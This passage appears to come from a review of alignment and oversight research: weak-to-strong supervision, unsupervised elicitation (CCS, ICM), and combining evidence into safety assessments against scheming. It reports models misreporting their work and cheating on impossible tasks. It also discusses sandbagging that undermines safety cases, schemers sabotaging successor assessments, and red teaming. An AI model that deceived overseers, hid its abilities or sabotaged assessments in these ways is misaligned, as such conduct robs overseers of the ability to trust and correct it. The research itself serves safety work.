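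Another experiment suggests that the number of benchmarks mattered most. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two benchmarks it had not seen. Three teams working on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) had one benchmark each. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the test questions was therefore not enough, which fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that testing more examples of the same requirement can't replace testing new requirements.

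The two studies also set different standards for success. A method in the August study passed if it beat an untrained model, while a PGR near 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels. The larger models in the August transfer test had at most 14 billion parameters, and none was a production system like Claude Sonnet 4.

Some of the August gains also shrank in the audits. Petri scored deception from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest, and the best method lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the possible improvement, compared with 82% on the benchmarks the agents worked on. A mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks brought no visible benefit in the audit. But for hidden instructions, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and warn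 against generalizing. Their check for lost abilities was also loose. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and these methods still passed.

One of their experiments came closer to weak-to-strong supervision. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the score came from Petri, and Sonnet 5 was choosing data to raise that score, so Petri could not serve as the independent check it had been for the smaller models.

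### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

Burns and colleagues used data from the same distribution to train the teacher, train the student and run the tests. But people supervising a superhuman system would often have to judge work unlike anything they had learned to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares these supervisors to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

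In one experiment, a teacher trained on ordinary photographs labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. The student learned from these labels and was tested on images with the same corruption. It did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds. The same procedure had produced a student better than its teacher on uncorrupted photographs, so testing the method only on those would not have revealed the problem.

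Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, a method that uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. Training then adjusts both the student and the weight given to each teacher. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN beat the best alternative methods by more than 30%, and it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without using any correct labels. However, it assumes that agreement is a sign of accuracy when training begins. In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in their random starting points, so their mistakes may have varied in ways that human mistakes would not. If all the teachers shared a misconception, RAVEN would start by training the student on it.

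### Learning when to trust the teacher

Developers could also try to predict which of a teacher's labels are correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network on questions with known answers to make this prediction from the teacher's activations. They then apply this *trust function* to questions without known answers and train the student only on the labels it scores highest.

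In one experiment, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests. A student with eight billion parameters reached 83.8% when trained on a random selection of the teacher's labels, 84.9% with the most trusted labels, and 85.2% with correct ones. The PGR for the trusted labels is 0.99. But the student had scored 77.3% before this training, which would already give a PGR of 0.76. A high PGR can therefore reflect what the student could do without the teacher. To avoid this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure the student's improvement over its score before training, as a percentage of the improvement it gets from correct labels. This is 82% for the random selection and 96% for the trusted labels.

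On chess puzzles, some students trained on trusted labels did better than students trained on the official answers. The largest student reached 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with official answers, partly because the official answers were not always the best moves. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the result fell slightly, to 43.6%. The ceiling in the PGR formula therefore depends on the quality of the labels used to set it, and a student can exceed it.

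Researchers also validate trust functions on known answers. A trust function trained on a large general-knowledge test had an AUROC of 0.92 on the five other multiple-choice tests, but one trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the same tests, little better than guessing. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar pattern when they trained the student to predict which questions it could answer, so that it could use its own labels for those. After training on school science questions, the predictor scored 0.89 on another science dataset but 0.48 on mathematics problems. Training on the mathematics problems raised the second score only to 0.69.

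Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small set of correct labels from the target task to choose how much trust to require before keeping a label. In their example, aiming for at most 10% wrong labels meant keeping only 16% of the teacher's labels. Developers can't do this where nobody can supply even a few correct labels. In chess, the trust function also favoured easier puzzles, so a student trained this way may get little practice on the hardest problems to judge.

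## Training on easy questions or on no labels at all

Developers who have only a weak teacher can try to pick out its good labels, or they can do without it. They could train a model on questions easy enough for people to grade, and hope that it also answers harder ones truthfully. Or they could use no labels and search for a set of answers that are consistent with each other. This assumes that a capable model already has some representation of what is true, and that true answers are consistent.

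### From easy questions to hard ones

*Easy-to-hard generalisation* is improvement on hard questions after training only on easy ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early evidence, which was mixed but included some hopeful results. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

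Much of this work relied on human judgments of difficulty, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. Their formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two scores. A model therefore has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most with neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than they had without training.

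The difficulty estimates were only weakly related to human ones. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of maths problems, but at −0.08 on another. Developers would have to choose their easy questions by what people can grade, so they may not know how much harder the other questions are for the model.

Kordi and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and other training methods may do better. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training Qwen models on 802 simpler planning tasks. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder tasks, and reinforcement learning helped most. But researchers could grade even the hardest group of questions in all these experiments, and questions that nobody can grade may be further from the training data.

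### A probe trained on consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. They turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", because otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.

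The probe converts each activation list into a probability that the text is true. Write $p_i^+$ for the "yes" version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for the "no" version. Training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2\right)$$

The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is small when at least one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, four possible probes would have these losses:

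| "Yes" is true | "No" is true | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe in the last row classifies cats as non-mammals, yet its loss is as low as that of the probe in the first row. CCS can divide answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires the correct answers, though they also describe a way to choose without them.

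On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 82% on the same model, apparently because the probe had found something that the misleading prompt did not change.

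A probe trained without labels may find something other than knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no feature of a question, there is a probe that tracks the feature and achieves the lowest possible loss. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. The proof does not show that training will find such probes.

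Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS training sometimes finds a feature other than truth. CCS had been good at separating positive film reviews from negative ones, but when they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the prompts, its accuracy fell to about 50%. From many random starting points, it learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The consistency term may also contribute little. They note that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, does about 97 to 98% as well as CCS on the original datasets. CCS may therefore have succeeded there because truth happened to be the most prominent difference.

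### Labels that predict each other

*Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM) compares the labels of many questions at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give each set of labels $D$ a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\right) - I(D)$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well a pre-trained model can predict each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling everything "true" could score well, because every label would be easy to predict. The search has five steps:

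1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

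Suppose the random start has labelled "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true, and the search picks "5 + 5 = 10" next. If it keeps the first label and labels the new sum false, the model might give the three labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so their logarithms add up to −2.8. If it instead labels "5 + 5 = 8" false and "5 + 5 = 10" true, each label might get a probability of 0.9, for a total of −0.3. The search chooses the second option because its total is higher, and this corrects the random mistake.

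Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging whether solutions to GSM8K school maths problems were correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions repeated common misconceptions, and which of two Alpaca chatbot responses was better. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models on each set of labels. The CCS figures come from probes, with the best layer and direction chosen for each task.

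| Task | Labels from the dataset | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Each Alpaca label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. In a task closer to a target case, the model decided which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, and ICM was right about 80% of the time, the same as a model trained on correct labels.

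Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They labelled a poem as the better of two if it mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They treat ICM, debate and similar methods as ways of finding answers that are jointly likely under a pre-trained model. The supervision comes from pre-training, so how well these methods work depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the real distribution of answers. Nobody can measure that match on questions that can't be graded.

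### An assistant trained without human labels

The most ambitious experiment used ICM to train a chatbot. In the original version of the paper, Wen and colleagues labelled 6,000 comparisons with ICM and trained a reward model on them. They used that model to label the rest of a collection of nearly 400,000 comparisons, then trained the final reward model on the collection. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. They trained two assistants from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each of these reward models. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the other.

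Another reward model, the one used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the same assistant. Both assistants had also received little training, and the publicly released version of Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

The revised paper replaces this experiment with one that uses Claude 4 Sonnet and much longer training. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were more accurate. This is still a strong result for a method without labels, but it no longer shows an overall advantage over human supervision.

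Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one full of correctly labelled examples, apparently because the examples showed the model what the task was. *Bootstrapping*, which uses the model's answers from one round as the labelled examples in the next, closed 83 to 100% of the gap when contradictions were removed between rounds. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around ten points with correct labels, but the simple methods gained much less or got worse. The researchers did not test ICM at that size.

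The TruthfulQA result also has a flaw. Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM's rule about contradictions used the correct labels on this dataset. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow, and the rule required all of them to have the same label. A model that knew London was wrong would therefore label the others correctly without having to know anything about them.

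Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca with the published code. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would again have required correct labels.

### What happens when the data are less convenient

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. In those sets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false items are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can find. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

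They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping. Bootstrapping stood in for ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. They also tried two remedies. One trains a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, hoping the labels will rule out irrelevant features. The other is an *ensemble*, which combines up to 256 different probes in case some of them track the truth.

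In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most prominent feature to the model.

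Features that occur naturally in the data caused similar trouble, even though the prompts stated plainly what the researchers wanted. On a dataset of political claims, they asked which were factually correct, but most methods' answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from a news site, they asked which were sexually explicit, and most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

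A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Its training data contained no commands, so the imbalance could not affect it. All these scores should be treated with some caution, because 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones contained commands written by a weaker model, and a detector could benefit from recognising that model's style.

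The maths results were less predictable. CCS and PCA got worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both training sets to cause problems, since subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false when the solutions are all correct or all wrong.

**Questions without an answer.** They mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. If $G$ is the set of maths scores and $X$ is an equal mixture of maths and political scores, then

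$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

This figure is 50% if the two kinds of score have the same distribution. It would be 91% if they had the same average but the political scores varied only a tenth as much. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that bootstrapping marked all the liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to separate maths from politics.

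The table shows how the main methods and remedies did. The column on malicious commands covers training sets that were at least 99% safe.

| Method | True political claims | Explicit comments | Malicious commands (AUROC) | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Followed political leaning | Resisted toxicity | 0.75 or less | Below 60% |
| CCS | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity | 0.75 or less | Below 60% |
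| Easy-to-hard probe | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity | 0.87 or 0.67 | Below 60% |
| CCS with easy labels | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity | 0.75 or less | Below 60% |
| Ensembles of PCA probes | Resisted political leaning | Followed toxicity | 0.75 or less | Below 60% |

The remedies helped in some cases, but not reliably. Ensembles avoided one distraction but failed on another, and CCS with easy labels added lost the advantage that the easy-to-hard probe had on malicious commands. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so ICM followed by fine-tuning might still do better.

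### Failures that nobody would see

The experimenters noticed these failures because they had the correct labels. Developers would use the same methods where they don't have correct labels, for example to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's inadequacy there "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". A probe that had learned political leaning would still have low training loss and give confident, consistent answers.

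Some of the scores also depend on known answers. For CCS and PCA, Canavan and colleagues followed Burns and colleagues in using the labels to decide which direction meant "true". A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would have scored 0.25 with the direction reversed. A developer could choose the direction using a few questions with known answers, but this works only if the probe behaves the same way on those questions as on the target questions, which is the bridging assumption again.

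Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with the difficulties developers expect in use. They add that passing such tests, including their own, would not be enough, because real tasks could have difficulties nobody has foreseen. They did not study models that deliberately interfere with the search for their beliefs.

### An exercise in Ancient Greek

*My unsupervised elicitation challenge* (Daniel Filan, 2026) describes a small natural test of the problem. Filan invited people who knew no Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6 to correctly complete a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from a textbook. Filan, who had been studying Ancient Greek for about a week, could see that the model made mistakes. Entrants could give the model any textbook or instructions, but they couldn't tell it the answers or use any Greek they knew.

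Filan did not reveal at first that the difficulty was the accents. The word for "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός on its own, but its accent changes in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος ("Greek word") because another word follows. When filling in the blanks, Opus 4.6 changed some accents but missed others. It had apparently learned the rules, since it corrected itself after several pointed hints and got the accents right when translating the same passage from English.

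Filan received just over 20 submissions, and none of those that used Opus 4.6 was correct. Entrants typically asked the model to check its work, or to produce many answers and choose the best. One researcher spent about $100 on a team of agents with a separate review stage, but that attempt also failed. Another entrant had Gemini do the exercise and asked other chatbots to check the result, and they all approved it even though it was missing an accent.

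About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which failed the exercise without reasoning but got it right on its first attempt when it could reason before answering. Filan doesn't know whether the improvement came from greater general ability or from a change in how the model splits text into tokens. A commenter who compared the two models found that they split the Greek words in much the same way.

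The challenge shows that a model can have knowledge that people without it cannot elicit, even when the model has no reason to hide anything. It is weak evidence about how common this is, because it covers one exercise and a few informal attempts. Nobody tried CCS, ICM or training on easier exercises, which require more than chat access. Some of the failure may also have come from a misunderstanding, since a student could reasonably think that a fill-in-the-blanks exercise asks for the listed words unchanged.

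Opus 4.7's success suggests that some gaps between what a model knows and what it does will close as models improve. Filan, who could read the accents, confirmed that this gap had closed. But someone who knew no Greek could have seen only that the two models gave different answers, and would have had to guess which to believe.

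## Combining validated tools into a judgement that a model is safe

Before a model is released, someone has to judge whether it is safe, using evidence that may include an audit, lie detector readings, experiments on model organisms and honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new model is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so about one in 100 models that developers rate as having a 1% risk of scheming should be a schemer.

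All this evidence comes from stand-ins, so somebody must judge how much each result reveals about the real model, and how much the results reveal together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are unreliable at both judgements, and that AI agents trained on human judgements will be too. An assessment could therefore be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system tried to sabotage it.

### Judgements that are hard to check

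A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a *fuzzy* task does not, and experts may reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes something look like one. In a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a model organism implies about a real model.

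Scientists have often misjudged such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

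Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that are harder to find than human ones. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

Current models already misreport their work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that oversell results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise a false report because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures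 don't measure how often agents make mistakes that reviewers miss.

### What a training proxy has to get right

If human approval is a poor guide to quality, developers could train agents on something easier to score. Bowkis and colleagues call the work that developers want done, such as designing honesty experiments, the *true task*. They call the easier substitute, such as predicting honesty-test results, the *training proxy*. The pairing works only if three claims hold:

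1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
2. That link survives the move from training to real use.
3. The performance itself survives the move.

Suppose an agent correctly predicts 90% of honesty-test results for today's models. The first claim fails if predicting these results never helped with designing experiments. The second fails if the agent also predicts 90% of a new model's results, but that model is honest only when it recognises a test, so predicting the results no longer helps anyone study its honesty. The third fails if the agent's accuracy drops on the new model.

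Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the first claim, because developers can reduce problems with the other two by continuing to train on data from real use. But developers can still score only the proxy in real use, so further training could keep the agent's predictions accurate without revealing whether they are still related to honesty.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

The weight of a test result depends on how much more often safe models pass than unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as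 likely with a safe model. Readers cannot tell the two procedures apart if a developer reports only the 90% figure.

Suppose a safe model passes each of ten studies 90% of the time and an unsafe one 45% of the time, so each pass favours safety by 2 to 1. If the studies are independent, developers can multiply these ratios, and ten passes favour safety by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of how models behave. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a shared assumption is false, and that unsafe models then pass each study 90% of the time, just as safe ones do. The odds become

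$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.8 \times 0.45^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 5$$

Starting from even odds, a developer who treated the studies as independent would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.1%. The correct figure is about 17%. More studies of the same kind would hardly help:

| Studies, all passed | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 20% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
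| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 4.98 to 1 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 5.00 to 1 |

Reducing the chance of a shared failure from 20% to 2% would raise the odds that the model is safe after ten passes to about 48 to 1, so checking for a shared failure is far more useful than running another ten studies. The ten passes also make a shared failure more likely. If the model was initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, they raise the probability of a shared failure from 20% to 33%, because a perfect record is more likely when unsafe models pass too.

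Studies can share a fault because the same AI model ran them, because their human reviewers have the same biases, or because they use the same methods. Checking the studies in pairs may not reveal this dependence. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the result of one toss doesn't help to predict the other result or whether the two match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. The model under study can also create a dependence. Kaur points out that if it uses a single strategy whenever it detects a likely test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

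Developers could base the assessment on a few key studies, which would be easier to combine. But if an agent picks the studies, developers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### An outside review of a real safety argument

Google DeepMind has published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Its premises are that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show these abilities on Google's tests, but only weakly support the claim that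 it lacks them in real use.

Because the danger requires both abilities, either set of tests could rule it out, but both sets assume that the model is not deliberately underperforming. The reviewers note that Google had not ruled this out, and a model that hid its abilities could do badly on both sets. The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence in numbers but published none, because the estimates would be highly subjective and the results overlapped.

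The reviewers also question whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. The comparison is imperfect because a model that caused harm on purpose might still have to get a dangerous change past the people checking it. But if ordinary checks can miss a change that damaging, a model may need less than expert stealth, and better stealth tests would not fix the argument. The reviewers judged the argument by the standards for a release decision, although they could not tell whether Google had used it for one or had meant it only as research.

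### The same model in two clinics

The reviewers could not tell whether Google's claim covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that this matters because deployed behaviour $B$ depends on three things:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

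$M$ is the model, $S$ is the *scaffolding* (the prompts, tools, memory and interface around it), and $C$ is the context, including the users and how people oversee the system. Two clinics might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. The first passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score, though the first is more likely to give dangerous advice.

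Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether a model's answers help users check them. They then tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding. Coders rated the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well the model helped users check its answers. A prompt asking for this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every kind of scaffolding. Each combination had only about 15 transcripts, and the ratings measure helpfulness to users rather than scheming. Still, a developer who replaces the model inside a product can't assume the old safeguards will work with the new one.

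Some researchers may object that only tests of the model itself allow fair comparisons between laboratories. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories could agree on a few standard kinds of scaffolding and test every model with each. This would add to the known cases, but a customer could still build scaffolding unlike any that had been tested.

### Certifying each generation with the last

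Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the work of assessing new models:

1. Developers build a first model, Agent 0, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning the next model, Agent 1, and on an overall safety assessment of it.
3. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2.
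4. The cycle repeats, with agents doing a growing share of the research.

The hope is that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. The plan could fail if Agent 0 is already scheming and sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about a third possibility, in which everyone believes a mistaken assessment.

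Suppose the honesty tests for Agent 1 miss one kind of lie. Agent 1 passes, learns from research that treats the tests as reliable, and uses them to certify Agent 2. The mistake can spread this way even if Agent 1 isn't scheming. If Agent 2 is scheming, it can then sabotage the assessment of Agent 3. Each assessment therefore has to cover both the next model's motives and whether people will be able to judge that model's research well enough to assess the model after it.

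### Known answers for research judgement

Researchers need examples with known answers to test whether agents or oversight methods can handle such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of examples, but their own objection that human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed applies to both.

One source of known answers is tasks that experts can grade but novices can't, as in sandwiching. These tasks can't show whether a method would correct mistakes that experts share. If a physicist in 1880 had graded students on whether the aether exists, a method that led every student to say yes would have earned full marks.

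The other source is finished research whose results an agent has not seen. The objection is weaker here because the answer comes from an experiment rather than an expert's opinion. Physicists who expected the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment to detect the aether were wrong. But finished studies cover only questions that somebody knew how to answer. In alignment research, the known result may be a model's score on an honesty test, which doesn't establish whether the model was honest. Predicting such results is the same training proxy as before.

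Single studies also don't test the skill of combining evidence. To test that skill, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents predict sets of related events. An agent might have to notice that ten election polls all used the same faulty sample. This would test whether agents can allow for shared errors in general, but not whether they would recognise one that alignment researchers haven't noticed yet.

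In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the finished-research test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would and rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

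The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. The papers were also plainly bad, so the results provide little evidence about whether the graders would catch the errors in a paper that looked good but was wrong. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft and raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

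### The case for automating anyway

Supporters of automated alignment research have long hoped to solve a smaller problem first. The podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes OpenAI's plan at the time to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that this goal requires less of the people who check the work. People who could align a superintelligence without AI help would have to be able to recognise good alignment research, so they should also be able to recognise it from an AI system of similar ability.

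Carlsmith accepts that this comparison is imperfect. People can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good research rather than please a reviewer, but they may have less reason to assume this of an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues' point about training for approval makes this difference more serious.

Carlsmith's main reply is that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where experiments expose many bad ideas and people have a good record of judging results. Agents could do much of this *empirical* research and use it to improve methods for checking *conceptual* research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could use an AI system to try to reproduce results withheld from its training. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether an oversight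 method helps people find them. However, people can plant only the mistakes they know how to make, and Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can do enough of the conceptual work themselves before they have to trust agents with it.

Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, makes a more practical case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that researchers can already measure progress on several problems, for example with automated audits or the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. They can also read and understand a human-level agent's work, and have models replicate the most interesting findings many times. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year, but he thinks automation could succeed without solving them all.

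A reader commented on the post that human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may make the same ones. Replication by the same model would reduce errors due to chance. But if the model systematically misreads a certain kind of experiment, ten replications would repeat the error, like the ten studies with a shared assumption. The reader added that even writing code involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot, so researchers can't collect all the fuzzy work in one place and check it there.

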